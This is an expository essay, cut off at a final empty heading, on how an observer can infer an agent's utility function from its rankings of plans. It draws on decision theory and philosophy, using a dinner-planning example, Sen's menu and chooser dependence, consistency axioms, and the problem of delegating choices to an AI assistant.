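# Inferring an Agent's Utility Function from Its Ranking of Plans

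## Plans, outcomes and what a utility function is

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the better an agent considers an outcome, the higher its number. Economists, decision theorists and designers of AI systems use such functions to describe what an agent wants in a form they can calculate with. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. The numbers are usually not known in advance, so an observer looks at how the agent ranks some plans, or which plan it picks, and infers numbers that would explain the ranking or choice. This is harder than it looks with people, because they care about more than material results, including whom a plan offends and who bears the responsibility for choosing it.

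An invented case will serve as the running example. Ana is arranging a farewell dinner. She ranks four plans, here from best to worst:

- W: the group votes, and a good restaurant wins.
- X: the group votes, and Ben's mediocre diner wins.
- Y: Ana herself picks Ben's diner.
- Z: Ana herself picks the good restaurant, and Ben is offended.

Ben does not mind losing a vote. Each plan's description includes the result of every vote, so nothing in the example is uncertain yet. A record of only the food cannot explain Ana's ranking.

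### From plan to outcome to preference

A plan is a course of action that someone can compare with others before carrying it out. An outcome is whatever the plan brings about, in as much detail as the analysis records. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) describe how plans relate to outcomes, focusing on computer programs that make plans. They let an outcome be either the state of the world after the plan has run or the whole history of states over the agent's lifetime. The analyst can choose either, but the set of possible outcomes must distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect.

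The agent has a preference ordering over these outcomes, which ranks them by the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. Wellman and Doyle require this relation to be complete (it compares every pair of outcomes) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

In a predictable world, the situation and the plan together fix the outcome. If ρ(π) stands for the result of carrying out plan π, then preferences over outcomes settle preferences over plans:

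π ≽ π′ if and only if ρ(π) ≽ ρ(π′)

Plans are ranked only by their outcomes, so two plans with the same outcome must tie. When effects are uncertain, a plan leads to what Wellman and Doyle call a prospect, a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent needs preferences over prospects as well. A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine those preferences. For example, someone who ranks a superb evening above a decent one, and a decent one above a disaster, could still prefer either the decent evening or a coin toss between the other two.

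Wellman and Doyle reason from outcomes to plans. The observer works in the opposite direction, using the agent's ranking of plans to infer a ranking of outcomes that could have produced it, then assigning utilities to those outcomes. This inference is reliable only if the description of the outcomes includes everything the agent cares about.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function u represents a preference ordering if u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. The utility is ordinal if its numbers represent only that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ordering, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well.

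Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless because only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. For example, if one pair of outcomes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, then at even odds the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers are equally valid, but the second pair now has the higher average, at 5.

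Cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which are usually measured using lotteries, or sets of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, assuming that the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Because the end points are arbitrary, utilities can't be compared across people. Two travellers can have identical utilities even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

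### Rankings, comparisons and choices

An observer might have Ana's whole ranking in writing, her answers to questions about two plans at a time (six questions for four plans), or only a record of which dinners she arranged when she had the chance. Answers to six separate questions can be inconsistent, but a written ranking can't, because each plan has one place on the list. A single choice reveals much less. Someone who takes one object out of five has shown how it compares with the other four, but nothing about the six pairs among those four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that she may never have ranked them, because she had no need to. Questions can also uncover preferences about things nobody gets to choose, such as which prize a lottery ticket wins.

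People's stated preferences are the ones they report, and their revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from their choices. The idea of revealed preference came out of a dispute over how to measure utility. Economists had largely treated utility as a quantity of pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should only make comparisons of more and less. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y if the agent ever picks X from a menu (the set of options on offer) that also contains Y. Most economists did not adopt Samuelson's definition in its radical form, but they still derive preference orderings from choices.

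Defining preference as choice makes preferences complete almost automatically, since the agent has to choose something. This settles the question of completeness too easily. If preferences are judgments, completeness is open to doubt. The encyclopedia's decision theory entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, which a person may not be able to do. Choices also depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student picks a degree course partly because of where she thinks it will lead, so an observer who is wrong about her expectations will be wrong about her wishes.

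Agents also make mistakes, so their actions and answers may not match what they would want on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson uses the term "ideally considered" preferences for those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The definition is clear enough, but there seems to be no easy way to derive these preferences from someone's actual ones.

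*How to determine your utility function*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests a more informal procedure, which is to imagine two outcomes and ask which seems preferable. It warns readers against asking what they would do, because they will then worry about the social consequences of making the "unethical" decision. This advice helps when the worry distorts the answer, but a person may care about those consequences in their own right, and then the procedure leaves out part of their utility function. Reflection is also not obviously better evidence of preferences than behaviour. One commenter reported dismissing things such as social hobbies as unimportant, then trying them and enjoying them a great deal. Another objected that past decisions, even with their faults, may be the best evidence anyone has, and the author conceded that the post had been too dismissive of them.

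### Why infer the function instead of writing it down

People may leave out many of their objectives if they are simply asked to list what they value and attach weights. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested the listing part in *Generating Objectives*. In their first study, MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They had all made this decision in real life, so they were well placed to name their objectives. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of the ticked items they had already written down in some form. The 62 participants with usable responses ticked 13.6 objectives on average, of which only 6.0 matched something on their own lists and 7.6 did not.

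Some of the gap may well arise because ticking a box is easy and a list from the experimenters prompts people to call things relevant that they would never have weighed. But the importance rankings make it hard to explain the whole gap this way. On average, participants had failed to write down four of the ten objectives they ranked highest. Of the participants, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Two further studies and a case at a high-tech company gave similar results. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, later traced the omissions to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough within that range to spell out each one.

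The LessWrong post includes its author's personal utility function. It is a sum of people's lives, happiness, fun and freedom of choice, plus beauty, with a large penalty for human extinction. The happiness of the author and those close to the author counts for more than that of strangers. When a reader asked why truth was missing, the author replied that keeping people well informed was probably a value too.

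An omission can do harm when a machine acts on the list. Wellman and Doyle use the example of a hungry monkey, a stock character of AI planning, whose goal is to have bananas. This goal divides outcomes into those with bananas and those without, and ignores all other differences, such as how long the monkey took, whether the bananas are any good, and whether it slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A program that chooses plans only by whether they achieve the goal will therefore often choose badly, and an analyst who judges its choices by the same standard will find nothing wrong.

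Completing the list would not solve this problem. Wellman and Doyle define a goal as something the agent wants other things being equal. They show that a set of such goals implies that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it meets every goal the other meets and the two agree in everything the goals leave out. When goals conflict, someone has to specify their relative strength, which is much of what a cardinal utility function contains.

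Ranking whole plans requires less of the agent, because Ana can put W above Z without naming what she cares about. The observer has to do the describing instead, and can leave things out just as the students did. But if no utility function can reproduce her ranking from the recorded features, the observer has evidence that the record or the model lacks something.

The result has two main uses. One is to act on someone's behalf, as when an assistant books Ana's dinner without asking her about every detail. Much of AI research rests on this idea, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one to people's comparisons of a system's outputs. The other use is to find out what an AI system itself favours.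 Training can leave a system with aims its designers did not intend, which researchers typically describe as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one intended. Detecting such a mismatch requires inferring what the system favours from its answers and choices. This does not presuppose that the system has a mind. Even philosophers who hold that preferences are mental states, and that machines have no mental states, accept that a machine can behave as if it were choosing from a ranking.

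### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the whole approach is wrong to start from preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, but a preference shows only which option a person ranked higher, not why. An observer who doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to predict how the person's preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse. Sometimes the reasons also don't settle which option is better. For example, someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to material security without political freedom may be unable to call either option better, yet may not find them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling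 decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options under several distinct concepts, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides.

The usual reply is that a utility function summarises a ranking and makes no claim about a mechanism in the head. Several utility functions can fit the same behaviour, as Arbital's *Utility function* notes, and the agent may not explicitly represent any of them. This reply reflects an old division between behaviourism and mentalism. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are constructs that redescribe dispositions to behave, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that most philosophers favour mentalism and most economists favour behaviourism. He argues that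 the mentalist interpretation is better for describing how people decide, but that the behaviourist one is indispensable for saying how they should decide.

The reply does answer one complaint. Another LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, objects that such functions treat values as static and don't account for deliberation. It contrasts them with a psychological model in which attention shifts between the anticipated payoffs until support for one action reaches a threshold. Someone who wants a utility function only as a summary can accept all of that, and the author grants in the comments that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* goes further, arguing that the behavioural reading makes it easier to infer a person's deeper attitudes from a pattern of preferences. If that is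 right, a ranking can help us infer an agent's reasons even when it doesn't include them.

The reply is weaker against the other complaints. If Ana could not say whether X or Y was better, there would be no complete ranking to summarise, and any answer an observer forced out of her would reflect the pressure to answer rather than a preference. A summary of past choices also does not by itself predict new ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function with no limits on its form can assign 1 to exactly the sequence of actions observed. Such a function fits those actions perfectly but does not help predict any others.

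A summary becomes useful for prediction when it describes outcomes by features that recur in new cases, and the natural features to pick are the agent's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this fix but doubt that it is enough, because many of the concepts people apply are not simple observable properties. To call an act helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act advanced it. Similarly, an observer who records "Ben is offended" as a feature of a dinner needs some way to tell whether he will be offended at a dinner that has not yet happened.

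## Deciding what counts as an outcome when offence and responsibility matter

If an observer records only the food at Ana's four dinners, there are two outcomes, a good meal and a mediocre one. Ana ranks W above X, so the good meal must have the higher utility. But she also ranks Y above Z, which requires the opposite, so no assignment of utilities fits both rankings. X and Y also count as one outcome, a meal at Ben's diner, although Ana prefers X.

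If the observer also records whether Ben takes offence, Z no longer counts as the same outcome as W, and the two comparisons stop contradicting each other. X and Y still look identical, because Ben is content at both. They come apart only when the record includes who decided. All four plans then lead to different outcomes, and a utility function exists. One that works adds 2 for good food, subtracts 1 if Ana decides and subtracts 3 if Ben takes offence:

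| Plan | Good food | Ana decides | Ben takes offence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Z | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Many other numbers would also fit Ana's ranking. If the contributions add up, the ranking requires only that she values good food, dislikes deciding, and dislikes Ben taking offence more than she values good food.

Food and decider alone would also distinguish the four plans. But in a utility function built on those two features, good food would have to raise utility after a vote and lower it when Ana picks. That function would predict that Ana picks the diner even in a week when Ben is away. A function that includes offence would predict that she picks the good restaurant that week. The ranking doesn't show which prediction is right, so the observer has to know more about Ana or ask her.

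The ranking also can't show whether Ana dislikes deciding or likes the group to vote, because in these four plans the group votes whenever she doesn't decide. A fifth plan in which Ana's manager picks the diner would help distinguish the two. If she ranks it level with X, she dislikes deciding, and if she ranks it level with Y, she likes the group to vote.

### Results and how they come about

Economists often describe an outcome by who ends up with what. Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this the culmination outcome. He contrasts it with the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process of choice, including who chose. His example is a garden party with one chair more comfortable than the rest. A guest who would be delighted if the host led her to that chair may still take a hard one when choosing for herself. Someone who records only where she sits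 will conclude that she prefers hard chairs. Among the comprehensive outcomes, she likes being given the comfortable chair best, then taking a hard chair, then taking the comfortable chair herself.

Sen suggests four motives for her restraint. She may want a reputation for being considerate, which could be useful later. She may think it wrong to grab the best seat. The looks she would get for taking it might spoil her enjoyment, a direct effect on her well-being. Or she may follow a rule of good manners without thinking about ethics or consequences.

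All four motives lead her to take the hard chair at this party, but they would lead to different choices elsewhere. If she arrives early and nobody can see who took which chair, neither concern for her reputation nor dislike of being stared at gives her a reason to avoid the comfortable chair. A moral objection to depriving the other guests would still apply. If nobody else is coming, that objection no longer applies either, though habit might keep her in the hard chair. An observer who has seen only the crowded party can't tell what she would do in either case.

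The process can affect a ranking through the person who chooses (chooser dependence) or through the other options on offer (menu dependence). Sen illustrates both with fruit. Let S be a basket with one mango, m, and two apples, a and a′. Let T be the same basket with a second mango, m′. In a notation close to his, x P(j, S) y means that the guest strictly prefers x to y when person j chooses from menu S. A guest, i, who likes mangoes better than apples but won't take the last one has these preferences:

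- Chooser dependence: a P(i, S) m, but m P(j, S) a
- Menu dependence: a P(i, S) m, but m P(i, T) a

She leaves the last mango when she chooses for herself, but is pleased if j hands it to her. When the basket has two mangoes, she takes one.

Menu dependence also occurs outside table manners. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell a case from Luce and Raiffa (1957) in which an arbitrator divides gains between two people. The arbitrator measures each person's disappointment by how far they fall short of the most they could have got. When some options that nobody was going to pick are removed, one person's maximum drops. The old division would now leave that person with no disappointment and the other with as much as before, so the arbitrator chooses a new division that disappoints both a little.

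How the menu came about can also matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an example from Gaertner and Xu (2004), in which someone reads the government's newspaper when several are available. The government then bans all the others except one that is fairly friendly to it. The reader stops reading newspapers in protest, even though the government's paper is still available with the same contents.

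### How good manners break the consistency conditions

Economists use consistency conditions to check whether a single ranking could explain a set of choices. C(S) is the set of options in menu S that the agent would be willing to take. C(S) may contain more than one option, since she may not mind, for example, which of two mangoes she gets.

- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is in C(S) and y is also in S, then no menu containing both has y in its choice set and x outside it.
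- Property α: if x is in C(T), and S is a smaller menu taken from T that still contains x, then x is in C(S).
- Property γ: if x is in both C(S) and C(T), then x is in C(S ∪ T), the choice from the two menus combined.

Property α, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call Chernoff's condition and state in an equivalent form, seems reasonable at first. For example, if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, she must be the fastest in Kenya. Property γ also seems reasonable, since a dish that is a best choice on both the lunch and dinner menus should be a best choice when the menus are combined.

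The guest with the fruit basket breaks α. She is willing to take m from T, which has two mangoes. S is T without m′, so by α she should also be willing to take m from S, but she takes an apple. She breaks the weak axiom too, because she accepts m when a is available in T, but accepts a and refuses m in S.

Sen proves that α and γ hold exactly when one menu-independent ranking explains all the agent's choices. The proof is short if C covers every finite menu. Call x at least as good as y if x is in C({x, y}). If x is in C(S), α puts it in the choice from each pair {x, y} within S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. If x is at least as good as everything in S, it is in the choice from each of those pairs, and repeated use of γ combines the pairs and puts x in C(S). The agent therefore always chooses whatever ranks highest. Conversely, anyone who chooses this way satisfies both conditions.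 α holds because an option that is at least as good as everything in a menu is at least as good as everything in any part of it. γ holds because an option that is at least as good as everything in each of two menus is at least as good as everything in their union.

An observer who asks only about pairs of options can miss violations of α and γ. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a rule studied by Baigent and Gaertner (1996), under which an agent never takes the single best item but takes the best of what remains. Suppose a guest who likes cake follows this rule with slices of three sizes. Offered any two slices, she takes the smaller. These choices are transitive, so the observer would wrongly infer that she prefers smaller slices. But when offered all three, she takes the medium one. This violates α, because she refused the medium slice when only the small one was beside it, and γ, because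 she took the small slice from both pairs that included it but not from all three.

In other cases, choices between pairs of options alone reveal a problem. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives an example, based on Sen's earlier work, of a guest who knows that the host will eat whichever fruit is left. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

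Even when α and γ hold, it may be impossible to represent the ranking with numbers. Suppose Ana is indifferent between restaurants A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C. From all three she would accept A or B. Her choices satisfy both properties, but her indifference requires all three restaurants to have equal utility, while her preference requires A to have more than C. They do violate the weak axiom, because she would accept either B or C when offered only those two, but accepts B and rejects C when A is also available. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Richter's 1966 result that a complete and transitive ordering explains the choices exactly when they satisfy a stronger condition, the congruence axiom. This axiom extends the weak axiom to chains of comparisons. If a chain of choices reveals x to be at least as good as y, no choice may reveal y to be better than x.

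A consistent record of choices can also hide indecision. If Ana can't rank X and Y but has to book something, she might book Y. Sen counts this choice as maximizing because she considered no available option better. Her booking shows that she didn't think X was better, but not that she judged Y at least as good as X.

### When the menu informs or the wording misleads

Some reversals look like menu dependence but have a different cause. In another case from Luce and Raiffa that Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, a customer offered steak or fish orders fish. When the waiter adds that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he wants steak only if the kitchen can cook it well.

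In a similar case of Sen's, a woman accepts an invitation to tea (mostly coffee in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' version) from a man she met a few hours earlier. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home instead, because she has learned something about him from the extra option.

Both people violate α, but neither necessarily cares about the menu for its own sake. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate such cases from the fruit basket by asking whether someone could state the agent's concern without mentioning the menu. "A well-cooked steak" doesn't refer to what else the kitchen serves, whereas "the last mango in the basket" refers to what else is in the basket.

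When a menu carries information, the remedy is to treat the option as a lottery. Suppose a good steak has utility 1, fish 0.6 and a bad steak 0. If the customer puts the chance of a good steak at 0.4, steak has an expected utility of 0.4, so he orders fish. If seeing snails on the menu raises that chance to 0.8, he orders steak. His utilities are the same in both cases. Other circumstances missing from the record can have similar effects. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a consumer who prefers cold salad to hot soup in warm weather and the reverse in cold weather.

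In a framing effect, the agent responds to the wording of options that are the same in every respect that matters to her. Ana might rank a restaurant higher when she hears that four in five diners liked it than when she hears that one in five did not. If someone points out that the two descriptions are equivalent, she will probably want to rank the restaurant the same way in both cases. The guest who leaves the last mango, however, won't want to change anything on being told that it's the same kind of mango as before. This test separates the clear cases, but it isn't perfect, because people can also decide on reflection that some of their manners are silly.

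It can be hard to tell which explanation applies. Suppose Alice is setting Bob's bonus. When the only options are a small bonus and a large one, she gives the small one. When she could also recommend him for a new project, she gives him the large bonus and doesn't recommend him. She may fear that Bob will find out he was passed over and resent her. The project may suit his talents so well that she now thinks he is more valuable to the firm. Or she may feel that she owes him something for not recommending him.

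If Alice would give the large bonus even if nobody could ever learn about the project, fear of resentment is not the explanation. Someone could also decide at random whether she may recommend Bob, and tell her so, so that she learns nothing about him from being allowed to. If she still gives the larger bonus when she could have recommended him, the set of options itself seems to matter to her.

### Redescribing the outcomes

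The usual way to restore consistency is to describe the options more finely. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general method for doing this. For each option x, the observer groups two menus together if choosing x from one doesn't differ from choosing x from the other in any way that matters to the agent. Each new option then consists of x and one of these groups of menus.

For the guest with the fruit basket, the relevant feature is whether a fruit is the only one of its kind. "A mango" becomes two options, "the last mango" and "a mango with another left behind". The small basket contains the last mango and the large basket doesn't, so the small basket is no longer a subset of the large one and property α doesn't constrain the guest's choices between them. Those choices fit a simple ranking: a mango with another left behind, then an apple with another left behind, then the last mango.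 Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that choices that satisfied the conditions before redescription still satisfy them afterwards. Some choices that broke α may come to satisfy every condition, including the existence of an ordering.

The conditions still rule out some choices after this change. If the guest takes an apple when the basket also holds two mangoes, but takes a mango when a third mango is added, she violates α even under the new description, because no mango is the last one in either case. An observer can therefore conclude that manners about taking the last fruit can't fully explain her choices.

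But the observer could go further and treat every menu as different. Sen objects that if "a mango from this menu" is always a new option, the consistency conditions forbid nothing. No two menus then have an option in common, so no choice from one can conflict with a choice from another. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues put it, a violation becomes a logical impossibility. A utility function is also easy to write down for any behaviour at all:

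u(x, A) = 1 if the agent chooses x from A, and 0 otherwise

The same trick works on circular preferences. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, takes an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", the preferences are no longer circular. The first version of A ranks highest, followed by B, C and the second version of A. The agent need not give a reason for the split.

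Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are entire histories of the world. The function can reward exactly what the agent did, as in the example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A machine that only twitches would maximise a utility function that rewards twitching.

So an observer learns nothing about the agent merely from the existence of a utility function. Its existence is informative when the observer has limited in advance which differences between outcomes may count, because some behaviour would then have fitted no utility function. Descriptions of Ana's dinners still need some history, since who decided is part of how the meal came about. They need enough history to include what Ana cares about, and enough repetition from one dinner to the next that her choices could contradict each other.

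### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how people may distinguish outcomes. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) is about the view, descended from David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive ones, while extreme Humeans do not. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, they can make any combination of preferences transitive.

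His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences form a circle, but they make sense if staying at home counts as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then the mountains, then staying at home as a coward.

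Broome allows outcomes to count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A second version of the condition lets people distinguish outcomes however they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless there is such a difference. Filipović reports that Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition, and they have the same effect on Maurice. If refusing the mountains is not really cowardly, then either "home" is a single outcome and his preferences are circular, or he must be indifferent between the two versions of "home" and his preferences are still circular. If it really is cowardly, he has what Broome calls a justifier, and his preferences are transitive.

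Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate buying some of these shares when particular others are on offer. He could split "Fiat" into two outcomes, just as Maurice splits "home". Broome's rule is attractive because it can disallow Herb's split while allowing Maurice's.

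It is hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a real trip. Whether this feeling justifies a distinction depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home. But we can't know that without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably care about the feeling. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred should not, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative.

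The philosopher James Dreier thought Broome's rule too restrictive and looked for a test that uses only the agent's own attitudes. In the test, as Mamou describes it, Maurice imagines a choice he could never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home as he would after turning down Rome. If he would prefer to stay at home, then he cares about which alternative he refused, and his circular choices are rational. His choices are not rational if he had just never noticed that they were circular.

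Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she picks home over Rome. The alternative therefore changes what Rome is like for her, not what home is like. She need not prefer any version of home to the mountains, so she can fail Dreier's test even though her choices seem reasonable. Dreier could respond by testing every such imaginary comparison, but Mamou thinks it unreasonable to expect people to work through all of them before they may describe their own options.

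In Mamou's own view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures whatever is relevant to the agent, and does not address whether the description is legitimate. A moderate Humean can therefore keep transitivity and leave the description to a separate theory of what is relevant to people. Filipović instead suggests giving up fine redescription, which would make transitivity a requirement in only some domains, perhaps investment.

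These philosophers are mostly asking when an agent is rational. An observer who wants to infer a utility function has a somewhat different problem, and Broome's rule fits only part of it. To predict an agent's choices, the observer should record the differences that affect them, however poor the agent's reasons are. If Herb reliably avoids Fiat whenever Volkswagen is on offer, a model that omits this will mispredict what he buys. Broome's rule becomes relevant when someone has to invest on Herb's behalf. Herb wants only a high return, so a good adviser would treat his hatred as a mistake. But an adviser should probably respect Maurice's concern about cowardice.

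Dreier's test is also more useful to an observer than Mamou's criticism suggests. The observer can't watch Maurice make an impossible choice but can ask him about it, and his answer is evidence of what he cares about even if it doesn't prove that he is rational. The observer could similarly ask Ana whether she would still prefer the diner if she could pick the good restaurant and Ben somehow didn't mind. If she would, the observer has probably misunderstood why she ranks Y above Z.

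Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain why an agent's choices alone can't settle what counts as an outcome. To test whether the choices are consistent, an observer must first describe the options. If the choices then appear inconsistent, either the description omits something the agent cares about or the agent is inconsistent, and the observer can't tell which. The agent might always have further concerns, so the observer can never be certain that the description is complete, and can conclude only that the agent is inconsistent if the description is correct and complete. They also reject the assumption that every apparent inconsistency must be due to a hidden concern.

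In practice, the best protection is again to use features that recur. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Mamou discusses, argues that people's preferences depend on the properties of their options. An evening at the cinema may attract John because he likes films and put him off because it would disappoint his mother. Properties such as "disappoints someone" or "the last of its kind" apply to many choices, so an observer who adds one to explain an odd choice can check whether it helps explain others. The observer can't do this with "a mango from this particular basket", because it applies to only one choice.

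An observer could also change the menu instead of the outcomes. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) treat the options that manners forbid as unavailable, so the guest picks the best remaining fruit. This can be tested, because two menus that leave the same permitted options must lead to the same choice. But it assumes that the guest never breaks the rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine someone who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might well take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. A utility function can represent this by subtracting a finite penalty for rudeness, like the 3 points that Ana loses when Ben takes offence. If manners are an absolute prohibition for Ana, an observer can't infer the size of the penalty from her choices.

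### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Chooser dependence is a particular problem for anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. The guest at the garden party would not take the best chair herself, but may be glad if someone gives it to her. A host who seated her according to her past choices would put her in a hard chair every time. In the notation used for the fruit, her own choices reveal only P(i, S), but the host needs P(j, S). The host can't infer P(j, S) from any number of her own choices without some assumption about how the two are related.

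Suppose an assistant takes over Ana's dinner and must pick either the diner or the good restaurant without a vote. If it copies Ana's ranking of Y over Z, it will pick the diner. Whether she would want this depends on why Ben takes offence. If he minds anyone overruling him, the restaurant is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to Ana and the diner 0. If he minds only when the decision comes from Ana, his friend, the restaurant is worth 2 and the assistant should book it. Ana's original ranking is equally consistent with both explanations. She may still feel responsible for what her assistant does, but that would lower the value of both dinners by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

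The delegate's independence matters too. A host who offers a guest the best chair does so on his own initiative. If the guest sends an assistant ahead to reserve it, that is much closer to taking it herself, and the other guests may think no better of her for it. Sen's four motives can also favour different choices here. If nobody knew the assistant was hers, sending one might satisfy her concern for her reputation, but a moral objection to depriving others would remain.

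Alice wants Bob to get the larger bonus if "I" could have recommended him for the project and didn't. If an AI system sets bonuses for her, "I" could mean Alice or the system. If it means Alice, the system should ignore opportunities that only it had. If it means whoever is choosing, a system that could have recommended Bob and didn't should give him a larger bonus than a system that couldn't have, even though both act for Alice. She never had to choose between these meanings when she set bonuses herself, so her past choices don't show which one she would want.

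The remedy is to include the chooser in the plans that the agent ranks. Experiments on giving and blame also vary who makes a choice while keeping the material result fixed. Ana could rank "my assistant picks the good restaurant" and "my assistant picks the diner" alongside her original four plans, with a note on whether Ben will know who decided. If she ranks the restaurant above the diner when the assistant picks, but below it when she picks, the assistant can book the restaurant even though she wouldn't book it herself.

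## Turning a consistent ranking into numbers

An observer can always put numbers on a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes. One way is to score each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Ana's dinners W, X, Y and Z then score 4, 3, 2 and 1. If A is better than B, then by transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A scores higher.

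The idea extends to a countable set, meaning an infinite set whose members can be listed as first, second and so on. Counts might now be infinite, so the observer gives the nth outcome on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ and adds up weights instead of counting outcomes. The total never exceeds 1, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Some sets are too large to list, such as the degrees to which Ben could take offence on a continuous scale. A complete and transitive ranking of such a set may have no utility function. Suppose Ana always prefers the dinner that offends Ben less, and considers the food only to break ties. At each degree of offence, she prefers a good meal to a bad one, so there must be a gap between their utilities. The gaps for different degrees can't overlap, because the slightest reduction in offence outweighs any difference in food. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two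 gaps share one. But there are more degrees of offence than fractions, so no utility function can represent Ana's ranking.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a consistent ranking can be represented by a continuous utility function if the ranking is also continuous and covers the kind of set economists usually study, such as all combinations of quantities of several goods. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, everything close enough to A is better than everything close enough to B. This condition excludes the absolute priority in Ana's imagined ranking, where a good meal beats a bad one at the same degree of offence but loses if it offends Ben even slightly more. With only four dinners, continuity excludes nothing, because an absolute refusal to offend Ben and a large finite penalty for offending him can produce the same ranking.

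These theorems show that suitable numbers exist, but the numbers are only ordinal, so any increasing transformation of them fits the ranking equally well. For example, the utilities 2, 0, −1 and −2 produce Ana's ranking, and so do their cubes, 8, 0, −1 and −8.

### Adding up separate contributions

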